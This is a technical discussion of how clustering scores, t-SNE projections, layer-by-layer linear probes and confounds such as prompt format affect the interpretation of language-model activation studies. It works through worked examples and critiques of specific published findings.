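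The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose there are 100 arithmetic and 100 translation prompts, and each of two clusters contains 80 of one type and 20 of the other. The clusters and task types agree on 68% of prompt pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so the ARI is only 0.36, even though the clusters match the task types for 80% of the prompts.

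The ARI also depends on the number of clusters. In the XOR example with 200 prompts, four clusters each contain only one label, but the ARI is 0.50 because each label is split across two clusters. With $k = 2$, k-means joins neighbouring corners, so each cluster is half one label and half the other, and the ARI is about 0.

Clustering can succeed even when the silhouette is low. In the 1,000-dimension example, the total variance is 10 along the class axis and 1 along every other axis. With enough prompts, the best split into two clusters separates the classes, with an ARI of about 0.99.

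Different clustering algorithms can give very different results on the same vectors. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered sentences from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, using activation vectors averaged over each sentence at layer 15. HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned as noise, meaning that they lay outside any dense region. The study therefore used k-means with 12 clusters, which assigns every sentence to a cluster and so would not have revealed this on its own. The k-means clusters agreed only weakly with labels for the sentences' meaning, with a normalised mutual information of 0.131 out of a maximum of 1.

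The number of clusters can be equally uncertain. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Every clustering method it tried gave more than two. When it sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to, it found one dominant comparison and many rare ones.

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) compared linear probes with density clustering on 90,000 images from 300 classes. In the image network ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost steadily across the layers. The clusters' ARI stayed at zero until about the layer where accuracy peaked, so the intermediate layers had linearly readable classes but no matching clusters. Doimo explains that a probe can use the labels to divide points of uniform density, whereas density clustering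 finds groups only if sparse regions separate them.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the silhouette to measure how well the clusters are separated, the ARI to measure whether different random starts lead to the same clusters, and adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters agree with up to 28 emotion labels. It then uses linear classifiers to test whether the labels can be predicted on new examples. Stability across random starts is worth checking separately because it tends to depend on the number of clusters, $k$. When *Clozing the Gap* (2026) clustered GPT-2's vocabulary repeatedly, the ARI between runs fell as $k$ rose, though it stayed far above zero.

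### Why k-means beats random partitions

To show that clusters are real, some studies compare their silhouette with that of random partitions into groups of the same sizes. Groups found by k-means will nearly always score higher, even when the data has no clusters, because the algorithm is designed to make groups compact.

A single normal distribution on a line has no clusters. k-means with $k = 2$ cuts it in the middle, and the two halves have a silhouette of about 0.55, compared with about 0 for random halves. In many dimensions the k-means silhouette is much smaller, but still higher than that of random groups. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports that k-means beat all 200 random partitions in each of 40 tests, but a single cloud of points with no clusters could have produced the same result.

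A fair comparison reruns k-means on data without clusters, as in the SigClust test described in *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023).

1. Split the real data with k-means into two clusters and compute the cluster index, which is the sum of squared distances to the cluster means divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean.
2. Fit a single normal distribution to the data, including its covariance.
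3. Draw many artificial datasets from it, run k-means on each and compute the same index.
4. Take as the p-value the share of artificial datasets with an index at least as low as the real one.

In the 1,000-dimension example, splitting a large sample by class removes 0.89% of the total sum of squares. A single normal distribution with the same covariance has no clusters, but k-means would remove 0.63% by splitting it across its longest axis. About 70% of the apparent improvement over a random partition would therefore occur without clusters. The remaining difference is detectable with enough prompts. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) likewise notes that assigning points by coin flips produces overlapping groups with almost equal means, so it does not test for clustering.

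Activation vectors may also fail to follow a normal distribution for reasons unrelated to clusters. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, replace the normal distribution with a flexible one that has a single peak. *Response to* (2022), a reply to critics of a study on psychiatric subtypes, rejects testing against a null model altogether, arguing that clusters have no universal definition and every null model is therefore an unproven assumption. A null model is still needed because k-means returns clusters even when the data have none, but the objection is a reason to state which one was used. A more pressing limit for prompts is that a few repeated templates are enough to make the data clumpy, so rejecting a single normal distribution is not evidence that the activations cluster by task type.

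When a researcher scores task labels instead of k-means clusters, shuffling the labels is a suitable baseline because the labels were assigned without using the distances.

### Scores computed on a projection

Many studies show their activation vectors in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods try to keep neighbours together and give up most other information about distance. For each point $i$, t-SNE first converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to all other points into probabilities,

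$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then arranges the points in the plane so that their neighbour probabilities come out similar. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the plot stays the same. The silhouette shrinks, though, because all distances become nearly equal.

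Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that t-SNE can produce a plot with perfectly separated clusters from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero. They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances between them by at most about 1%. Different changes led to strikingly different t-SNE plots.

The 1,000-dimension example comes close to this situation. The 999 dimensions without a class difference add about 1,998 to every squared distance. If they added exactly that amount, t-SNE would draw the same plot as for the class axis alone, with two clear groups. But the amount varies with a standard deviation of about 89, more than the 36 that the class difference adds. With a few hundred prompts, roughly one point in five has its nearest neighbour in the other class, and the plot may blur two groups that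 a linear classifier separates almost perfectly.

A silhouette computed on plotted points measures clustering in the plot, which may differ from clustering in the original data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example of two UMAP runs with the same settings. The first plot splits a class in two, with another class in between, while the second keeps that class whole. The second plot has a higher silhouette, but this doesn't establish which plot matches the original data.

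In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave several language models 60 questionnaire items, each about one of five personality traits, and computed silhouettes on two-dimensional UMAP points. In Llama 3 8B, the silhouette tended to fall in later layers, which they describe as the traits mixing. Linear probes on the full vectors reached high accuracy by about a fifth of the way through the models and stayed accurate through the last layer. The traits may become less clustered with depth, but showing this would require computing the silhouette on the full vectors.

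### Verbs, hallucinations and languages

Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, report one of the sharpest disagreements between measures of clustering and separability. They compared phrasal verbs such as "give up" with prepositional verbs such as "look at" in BERT, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The GDV of the verb's activation vector was never stronger than $-0.049$. Yet on verb combinations absent from the training data, logistic regression reached 99% accuracy at layer 6, and a linear support vector machine did so at layer 8. The GDV was strongest at layers 3 and 4, where both classifiers did worse, and it did not correlate significantly with accuracy across the layers.

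Both of the classifiers that Kissane and colleagues use are linear, so an accuracy of 99% means that a flat boundary divides nearly all the test sentences correctly. They nevertheless conclude that the two verb types may not be linearly separable and that the probes detect a nonlinear distinction, because they mistakenly treat the GDV as a measure of linear separability. By the approximation above, a GDV of $-0.049$ means that verb type accounts for roughly 7% of the standardised variance, and in the 1,000-dimension example 0.09% is enough for near-perfect classification. A better reason for caution about the 99% is that the 1,145 test sentences contain only nine different verb combinations.

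The two kinds of measure agree much better in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), where Cheang, Chan and colleagues study false answers. They asked two models for facts about people, such as a parent's name or a date of birth, and divided the wrong answers into two groups. Associated hallucinations, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, depend strongly on what the model has learned about the person, while unassociated hallucinations depend on it only weakly. The table compares each group with correct answers. The probe used the last token's vector at the last layer. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

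| Wrong answers compared with correct ones | Model | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.397 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unassociated | Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Associated | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.002 | 14.2 | 0.69 |
| Associated | Mistral-7B | −0.001 | 25.3 | 0.63 |

Silhouettes of 0.33 to 0.40 are high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. By the same approximation, the distinction would account for roughly 40% to 50% of the variance. The near-zero values are less informative, because they are only slightly lower than the value in the 1,000-dimension example, where a linear classifier is almost never wrong. Only the probe shows that associated hallucinations are hard to tell from correct answers, and its AUROC of 0.69 also shows a weak difference that the silhouette does not detect.

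*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found that clustering and probe results agreed across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a ratio measuring the separation between true and false answers rose through the early layers and levelled off where the probes did best. Such agreement is likely when the distinction between classes accounts for a large share of the variance, or when that share rises together with how clearly the classes separate along the direction that distinguishes them.

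Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, computed two silhouette scores on the same activation vectors. They translated each of a set of queries into several languages, then grouped the prompts by language for one score and grouped the translations of each query together for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language score was high in early layers, low in the middle and high again towards the end. The query score followed the opposite pattern, and exceeded the language score by the most at layer 14 of 32. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, the layer with the largest such difference was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

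A low silhouette score for language in the middle layers means that language accounts for less of the distance between prompts there. A linear probe might still identify both the language and the query at every layer.

The two silhouettes are also not quite on the same scale. Grouping by language gives a few large groups, while grouping by query gives many small ones. With more groups, the nearest other group tends to be closer, which lowers the score even for random labels. Subtracting a shuffled-label baseline from each silhouette before comparing them would correct for this. Yang and colleagues have separate evidence that the choice of layer matters. They trained a small classifier of harmful requests on activation vectors from their chosen layer and used the result to guide the model's answers. Harmful requests then succeeded 2.8% of the time on average in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared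 with 8.0% when they trained the classifier on the last layer.

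## Reading the results layer by layer

Probe accuracy for task types often rises in the early layers, stays level through the middle of the model and sometimes falls near the end. Each of these patterns has several possible explanations, and accuracy alone is rarely enough to tell which one is right.

### Information and readability

A layer sees the prompt only through the vectors that the previous layer passes on. Write $H_l$ for the activation vectors at all token positions after layer $l$, and $Y$ for the task type. Because each $H_l$ is a fixed function of $H_{l-1}$,

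$$I(Y; H_L) \le \dots \le I(Y; H_1) \le I(Y; H_0),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For six equally common task types, there are $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits to reveal. If the text of a prompt determines its type, the embeddings at layer 0 already contain all of them, and no later layer can add any.

Probe accuracy can still rise from one layer to the next. The data processing inequality applies to all positions together, but a probe usually reads only one, and attention can bring information to that position from the others. A layer can also take information already present in another form and make it linearly readable. For example, if two task types form an XOR arrangement at layer 5, a logistic regression probe stays at chance. The MLP in layer 6 can add a nonlinear coordinate that makes them linearly separable, even though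 both layers contain the same information about the label.

A position can even lose information and later regain it, as *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) describes in models trained to fill in masked words. As a token's vector takes in context, it loses some information about the token's identity. That information reappears in the top layers, where the model needs it for its output. This is consistent with the inequality because other positions can preserve what one position loses.

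### Why the curve starts at chance

If every prompt ends with the same template token, the last-token vectors at layer 0 are identical, so a probe's accuracy there is exactly $1/K$ for $K$ equally common types. Any rise above $1/K$ at later layers reflects information that attention brought from earlier tokens.

Models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding, so the last-token vector at layer 0 depends on prompt length. A probe at that layer can then beat chance if arithmetic prompts tend to be shorter than translation prompts. Llama and Qwen3 models encode position inside the attention step instead, so their last-token vectors at layer 0 are identical for all prompts that end in the same token.

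The first jump in accuracy may involve very little computation. One attention step gives the last position weighted averages of linearly transformed embeddings from the whole prompt, which is enough to convey roughly which words the prompt contains. If arithmetic prompts contain "plus" and translation prompts contain "French", a probe at layer 1 can tell them apart even if the model has not computed which task either prompt requires.

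### Baselines from embeddings and untrained networks

For labels on single words, such as part of speech, the word's own embedding is a natural baseline because it shows how well the label can be predicted without context. For task types, if every prompt ends with the same token, that token's embedding is identical across prompts and useless as a baseline. A better baseline is the average of all the prompt's token embeddings, which roughly captures which words the prompt contains but not their order. If the best layer barely beats this average, the rise in the curve may show little more than word information moving to the last position.

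An untrained network with the same architecture gives a second baseline. Its last-token curve would also start at chance and rise at layer 1, because even random attention mixes earlier tokens into the last position. The rise is evidence of learning only if the trained model's curve climbs higher. A researcher can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers, to isolate what the layers learned.

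Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network as on the trained model. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* cites a finding by Zhang and Bowman that untrained recurrent networks outperformed trained ones at predicting which word they had read. Training can make some distinctions harder for a probe to read, so if the trained model's curve falls below the untrained model's, that is not necessarily a mistake.

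### Plateaus

Once accuracy is high, it often stays high for many layers. The residual stream explains this without any further work by the model. If $\delta_l$ is the difference between the mean vectors of two task types after layer $l$, and $\bar{u}_{A,l}$ and $\bar{u}_{B,l}$ are the mean updates that layer $l$ adds for each type, then

$$\delta_l = \delta_{l-1} + (\bar{u}_{A,l} - \bar{u}_{B,l}).$$

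If later layers add the same update on average for both types, the difference stays unchanged in the residual stream. Raimondi and Gabbrielli interpret their plateau this way, writing that the model preserves the structure rather than repeatedly recomputing it.

A flat curve could also have other explanations. Later layers could erase the distinction and write it again in another direction. Accuracy could be at its ceiling, either 100% or a lower value set by label errors, while the separation keeps changing. If arithmetic answers start with a digit and translations with a French word, a probe near the end of the model can also recover the task type from the model's prediction of the next token, even if the earlier distinction has faded.

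### Testing a probe at another layer

A researcher can test the carry-forward explanation by training a probe at layer $l$ and applying it, without retraining, at a later layer $m$. Writing $u_k$ for the update that layer $k$ adds to a prompt's vector, the score at layer $m$ is

$$w \cdot x_m + b = (w \cdot x_l + b) + w \cdot (u_{l+1} + \dots + u_m).$$

The score from layer $l$ is still part of the sum. If later updates change little along $w$, the layer-$l$ probe also works at layer $m$. If it fails there while a newly trained probe succeeds, the types are still separable, but later layers have changed the direction in which they differ or added a lot of variation along the old one.

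A probe trained at one layer can also fail at a later layer only because the scores have shifted. Suppose the layer-10 probe scores arithmetic prompts at 3 and translation prompts at $-3$, with a threshold of 0, and the next ten layers add 5 to every score. The scores are now 8 and 2, so the probe labels everything arithmetic and its accuracy drops to 50%, even though the two types are as far apart as before. Subtracting each layer's mean before applying the probe avoids this. Reporting AUROC also works, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would be 1 here.

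In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracks how the direction between two class means changes across layers by measuring the cosine between the directions at neighbouring layers. A companion paper by Henry finds that this direction keeps rotating while the classes are moving apart and settles afterwards. Probes trained at layers on the steep part of a curve may therefore transfer worse than probes trained on the plateau.

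A probe can fail to transfer to a distant layer even when the cosines between neighbouring layers are high. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees. Over 11 layers, the direction turns by about 89 degrees if every step turns it the same way in the same plane, but only by about 27 degrees if the steps go in unrelated directions. Testing the probe at the distant layer distinguishes the two cases.

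### Late falls

Accuracy near the end of the model can fall because later layers remove the distinction between task types or because they add variation that obscures it. Suppose two task types have means 6 apart along one axis, and prompts of the same type vary along it with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at the midpoint classifies 99.9% of prompts correctly. If later layers raise the standard deviation to 3 without changing the means, the same threshold classifies only 84% correctly.

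The cross-layer test also helps here. If the old probe's mean scores for the two types stay equally far apart while the scores within each type spread out, the new variation has obscured the distinction. If the means move closer together, later layers have cancelled the difference along that direction. The fitting procedure can also cause a fall, because vectors grow longer with depth, which changes the effect of a fixed penalty from layer to layer.

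Published results often show a fall in the late layers, but not always. Bouwens saw one in Mistral-7B and reports that late-layer behaviour differs between architectures. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that middle layers often did better than the last layer across 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to represent texts. In the models that Li and Subramani probed, grammatical endings stayed linearly readable through all the layers, unlike dictionary forms. The shape of the curve can therefore differ between labels in the same model.

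The usual explanation for a fall in the last layers is that they shift the residual stream towards predicting the next token. This is plausible for task types, because two arithmetic prompts with different answers need different output words, and the updates that produce those words add variation within the type. The explanation is much less plausible for a label that the model has to output.

### Separability levels off before alignment

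Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied labels of that kind. They gave models classification questions, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, usually after eight worked examples. At the last step, the model compares its final vector $h$ with an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. With output vectors $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the two label words, the model prefers $A$ exactly when

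$$(E_A - E_B) \cdot h > 0.$$

This is a linear classifier with a direction fixed by the model's weights, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best hyperplane through the origin. The two are equal if the best direction is $E_A - E_B$ and no third word outscores both labels. A model can therefore answer badly even when its classes are perfectly separable, because the separating direction is not aligned with $E_A - E_B$.

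Across seven Llama and Gemma models, the researchers measured separability as the held-out accuracy of a logistic regression probe, and alignment as how far the classes differed along $E_A - E_B$. In Llama 2 70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low until then and rose sharply afterwards. Without worked examples, separability was almost as high but alignment rose much less, so the examples improved accuracy mainly through alignment. Separability also rose before alignment with 4 to 24 examples, even when the examples had uninformative labels, which lowered both alignment and accuracy.

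When there are fewer prompts than dimensions and the prompts are in general position, some hyperplane always separates the sample perfectly. The theoretical bound is then 100% for any labels, which limits its practical use. The probe's held-out accuracy is informative, but it is not a bound, because a probe trained on few prompts can do worse than the model's own output vectors. The evidence for two stages comes from the shapes of the curves. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in Llama-3-8B. It also reports that the model's candidate words narrowed sharply to the possible labels in later layers when it had worked examples, but stayed spread out without them.

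These labels were answers the model was about to write, whereas task names such as "arithmetic" and "translation" usually are not, so the result gives no reason to expect an alignment stage for task types. But alignment rose most while separability was flat, which shows that representations can change a lot while probe accuracy stays level.

### Onset, best layer and centre of gravity

Researchers often reduce a curve to one number. The table shows an invented curve for a model with eight layers and two task types. The second row of the table gives the accuracy of a cumulative probe, which can use all the layers up to that layer.

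| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one layer (%) | 50 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 86 |
| Accuracy, all layers so far (%) | 50 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The onset is the first layer whose accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. It is layer 2 with a threshold of 85%, layer 3 with 90%, and layer 6 with 93%. The choice of threshold hardly matters where accuracy rises steeply, but where the curve is nearly flat, a one-point change can move the onset by several layers. This definition also does not account for whether accuracy later drops below the threshold.

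Layer 6 scores best, but by only one point over three other layers. Trying every layer introduces selection bias, and where the maximum of such a flat curve falls is also mostly chance. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that part-of-speech information in Dutch and multilingual models was spread over more layers than the peak suggested. Henry also objects that the best layer shows where a distinction is easiest to read but not how it got there.

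Tenney, Das and Pavlick introduced two averages in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). The expected layer weights each layer by the accuracy it adds to a cumulative probe. If $\Delta_l$ is the gain from including layer $l$,

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, \Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}.$$

In the table, the gains are 20, 15, 6, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0 points, so the expected layer is $78/43 \approx 1.8$. Layer 0 is the baseline, so the measure excludes information already present in the embeddings. The single-layer curve would give 0.6, because its fall in the late layers produces negative gains that are weighted by large layer numbers. The measure needs cumulative probes because 0.6 is below layer 1, the first layer with any gain.

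To compute the other average, the centre of gravity, the researcher trains a single probe on a weighted sum of all layers, $\sum_l s_l x_l$, and learns the weights $s_l$ together with the probe. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the centre of gravity is $\sum_l l \, s_l$. If all layers have the same weight, the centre of gravity is in the middle of the model, so a value near the middle can mean either that the middle layers matter or that no layer stands out.

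The two averages can differ widely. In a 24-layer BERT model, Tenney and colleagues found that the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that a probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics in the early layers but needs later layers for harder ones. The two results can be compatible because one measure shows where most examples become predictable and the other shows which layers are most useful when all are available.

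*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) objects that the learned weights ignore differences in vector length. Suppose layers 5 and 20 are equally useful, but the vectors at layer 20 are four times as long. The layers then need weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to contribute equally to the sum, which puts the centre of gravity at 8 rather than at their midpoint, 12.5. Scaling the vectors at every layer to a common length before mixing them removes this effect.

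With these averages, Tenney and colleagues found that BERT handled parts of speech earliest, then sentence structure and the roles of words, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Li and Subramani retested this order on 25 models in *Echoes of BERT*, a 2025 version of their paper, and again found grammatical information early and information about longer stretches of text late. The version published in 2026 concentrates on dictionary forms and grammatical endings. All of these labels apply to words or to relations between them, so the order doesn't help much in predicting which layers will show a difference between recall and arithmetic prompts.

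### Bloom levels in four models

Raimondi and Gabbrielli measured onset for whole prompts, defining it as the first layer where a probe's accuracy is at least 90%. They used 1,128 questions, 188 for each of the six Bloom levels. At every layer of four models, they normalised the features of the last token's vector, trained a logistic regression probe on them, and measured its accuracy by stratified six-fold cross-validation.

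| Model | Layers | Onset | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 34 | 11 | 32% |

Probe accuracy was already well above chance (16.7%) at the first layer, then rose and levelled off. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the high starting accuracy to the questions' wording. To test how much wording could explain, they trained one text classifier on word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily, and another on sentence embeddings from outside the model. The first reached 73% and the second 62%. With 1,128 questions, the gap between 73% and the probe's 90% is far too large to be sampling noise. The model's vectors therefore provide more than these two baselines could extract, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

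The early onsets in three models also limit what the probes can have detected. Two layers allow only two rounds of attention, so the probe in Qwen3 must rely on something the model can assemble from the question's words that quickly. This fits a distinction based on phrasing, such as "define" versus "design", at least as well as one based on the mental work a question demands. Most of the probes' errors were between neighbouring levels, as they would be if the vectors reflected the order of the taxonomy, but the probes also confused Apply with Create, which are three levels apart. That confusion may also reflect phrasing, as Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect it occurs because both kinds of question often take the form of a command.

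The onsets are less comparable than they appear in the table. The two Llama-based models are closely related, so their agreement at layer 4 is not independent evidence. Accuracy measured on 1,128 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points near 90%, which can shift the onset wherever the curve is almost flat. Gemma would have an onset of 11 whether it reached 88% by layer 5 or only by layer 10. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also chose layer 5 as a common reference for all four models, although Gemma reached the threshold six layers later.

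### Do growing distances mean growing separation?

Raimondi and Gabbrielli also measured the Euclidean distance between the mean vectors of neighbouring Bloom levels, which does not depend on a probe. In Llama, the distances were small in the early layers, rose sharply from about layer 5 and kept growing with depth. The other models showed the same general pattern. They conclude that deeper layers amplify the differences between Bloom levels.

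The distances are not adjusted for vector length, though, and vectors get longer with depth. If the distance between two means grows from 2 to 8 while the spread within each level grows from 10 to 40, the levels overlap exactly as much as before. Probe accuracy would then stay flat, as it does here, because normalising the features removes any overall change of scale. The flat curve is equally consistent with real amplification if accuracy has reached a ceiling.

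The distances would grow somewhat even if the labels were meaningless. The means of two random groups of 188 questions would lie about $\sqrt{2/188} \approx 0.10$ times the within-group spread apart, so this distance would quadruple along with the spread. Growing distances do show that the layers are not just carrying the difference between the means forward, since that would leave it unchanged, but they do not show that the levels become easier to tell apart.

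Henry corrects for this by dividing by the spread within the classes:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_{A,l} - \mu_{B,l} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{A,l} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{B,l}\right)}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. Doubling every vector leaves $S(l)$ unchanged. Applied to the Bloom questions, together with a shuffled-label baseline, it would show whether the distances grow faster than the vectors do.

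Like the clustering scores, $S(l)$ counts variation in directions unrelated to the classes. For example, two layers could each have 100 dimensions, class means 2 apart and a total variance of 100 within each class, so that $S = 0.2$ at both. If the variance at one layer is spread evenly, the best linear classifier there is right 84% of the time. If a single unrelated dimension at the other layer accounts for 90 of the 100 units, there is much less noise in the remaining dimensions, and the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Henry acknowledges this limit and presents the measure as a proxy that needs no training.

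A Concept Allocation Zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in $S(l)$, bounded by the low points on either side. Henry looked for these zones in 35 models, using texts that differed in one of seven concepts, such as sentiment, negation or credibility, and found an average of 2.2 zones per concept per model. In Pythia-1.4B, sentiment had one peak, at 42% of the model's depth. The order of events in time had two, at 17% and 50%, so reporting only the best layer would leave out the earlier peak.

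The number of zones depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Henry's procedure counts peaks as low as 0.5% of the highest value and merges those separated by only a shallow dip, without testing for statistical significance. A researcher could check whether a second peak is real by resampling the prompts with replacement and seeing whether the peak reappears at about the same layer. None of the seven concepts is a task type, but the same procedure would work for any pair of task types.

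### Rankings that change with preprocessing

Bouwens compared the depths at which 16 task categories became decodable in four models. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others.

The exact order of the categories depended heavily on how Bouwens prepared the vectors. The default ranking, which used standardised values, had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and 0.101 with the ranking from vectors scaled to length 1. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. With 16 categories, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so neither alternative clearly reproduced any part of the default order.

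Small samples probably contribute to this. With about 13 prompts per category, classifying one prompt differently changes a category's accuracy by more than 7 points, enough for it to cross a threshold several layers earlier or later. Preprocessing also changes which dimensions the penalty restricts most, so the probe can classify borderline prompts differently even though the model's computation is the same.

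Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Bouwens calculates that with 16 categories, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two models' rankings only if the true correlation was at least about 0.65. It would usually miss a moderate correlation of 0.4. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable in the early, middle or late part of a model.

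## Telling the task type apart from prompt format and data source

Prompts of different task types usually differ in other ways too, and a linear probe can reach high held-out accuracy by detecting any of those differences. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest but correlates with the label and is present in the recorded data. Whether a variable is a confound depends on the question. An engineer who only wants to send each prompt to the right tool can use any cue that will also hold for future prompts, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model distinguishes arithmetic from translation has to rule such cues out.

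### How confounds arise

Suppose a researcher takes prompts for four task types from four places, as in this invented example.

| Task type | Source | Typical length | Format | Usual topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | School exercises | 60 words | Short story, then a question | Shopping, distances |
| Translation | News articles | 120 words | Instruction, then a passage | Politics |
| Recall | Quiz questions | 10 words | One question | History, film |
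| Tool use | Booking chats | 25 words | Request | Travel |

Any one of the last three columns would be enough to identify most prompts' task type. Attention brings all of this information to the last token, where the probe can use it.

Labelling prompts by instruction instead of source removes some of these differences, but the words of the instruction still vary with the label. Having a language model write all the prompts doesn't solve the problem either. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes datasets designed to avoid patterns that give away the label, but warns that its test accuracy may be misleading because one model wrote all the training and test examples from the same prompt.

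Some features that correlate with a task type are arguably part of the task. Arithmetic prompts contain numbers, and a model that recognises arithmetic presumably does so partly by detecting them. A researcher can still test whether the probe responds to the need for a calculation or to any digits, for example by including recall questions about dates.

Probes can rely on features other than the property they are meant to detect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probe scores to individual features inside a language model. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature responded almost equally to positive and negative prompts, so it probably detected the kind of text. A truth probe relied partly on a feature that responded to proper names and academic settings.

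Cross-validation and permutation tests do not detect these confounds, because each confound predicts the real labels in every fold. Collecting more prompts from the same sources makes the result more statistically significant without removing the confounds.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

Sahoo and colleagues designed their study to expose this problem. They gave Qwen3-14B their 750 problems, each labelled deductive, inductive or abductive according to its source benchmark. All the problems used one template, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and a letter as the final answer. They switched off the model's separate thinking mode because the thinking text might differ between kinds of reasoning. The model answered 86% correctly.

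Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% at layer 32 of 40. None of 5,000 label shuffles reached that accuracy. The researchers then examined the role of format in four steps.

1. They trained a probe to predict the source benchmark. It also reached 100%.
2. They trained a classifier on nothing but the number of answer options, which is two for the abductive benchmark and four for the others. They report an accuracy of 33.3%.
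3. They kept only the two benchmarks with four options. The probe remained nearly perfect, so it did not depend on option count alone.
4. They used ridge regression to predict each activation vector from the source, the option count and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, both for the kind of reasoning and for the source.

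Sahoo and colleagues conclude from the last step that format accounts for the entire separation.

They also looked for differences in the model's written reasoning by writing a short description of each kind of reasoning and matching each response to the description with the most similar last-layer vector. The match agreed with the problem's label in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with 645 or more responses, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the responses do vary somewhat with the label, possibly because of their topics. Comparing a response's vector with that of a short description is also a crude way to detect a reasoning strategy.

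In the final test, the researchers steered the model by adding the difference between two class means to the residual stream at layer 32 while it reworked problems it had got wrong. The model answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. The p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well, since $(5+1)/(20+1) \approx 0.286$.

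This test used at most 15 problems, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one problem. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so the chosen direction would have had to beat every random one to be significant at the 5% level. The result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

### Why the fall to chance was nearly guaranteed

The regression in step 4 removed the effect of data source, which is identical to the class label. It therefore predicted the class mean for each vector, and subtracting that prediction gave all three classes the same mean.

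For example, suppose deductive problems lie at 10 and 12 on a number line and inductive ones at 2 and 4. Subtracting each class's mean (11 and 3) from its points leaves −1 and 1 in both classes, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. In many dimensions the classes may still differ in shape, but by the equal-means theorem no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than a constant predictor.

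Ridge regression shrinks its predictions slightly, so it does not completely remove the differences between class means. With 250 problems per class and a penalty of 1, regression on the source alone would leave $1/251$ of each difference, or about 0.4%. Adding option count and response length as predictors does not restore the removed part.

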